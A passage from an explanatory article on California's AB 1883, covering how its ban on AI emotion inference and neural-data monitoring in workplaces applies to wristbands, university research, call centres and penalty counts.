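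It is also unclear whether skin conductance counts as neural data. The definition covers measurements of the brain and the rest of the nervous system, so it includes EEG. Skin conductance reflects nerve activity but is a measure of sweat, and the law excludes information inferred from non-neural data. An employer might argue that the neural-data part of the ban doesn't cover a wristband that measures skin conductance, though using the wristband to infer stress could still count as predicting an emotional state.

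Research has no general exemption. If a University of California laboratory recorded university staff for an emotion study and analysed the results with AI, it might have to show that its equipment was not a workplace surveillance tool. Studies of students or outside volunteers would not raise this problem unless the university employed them.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. Barnes & Thornburg points out that the total depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 1,000 monitored employees counts as one violation, the maximum is $500,000, and it would be far higher if every call counted as one. The legislature removed an explicit right for employees to sue, but the final text still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty.

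AB 1883 does not protect customers. A California call centre that stops analysing its agents' emotions in January could still estimate how angry callers are without breaking this law.
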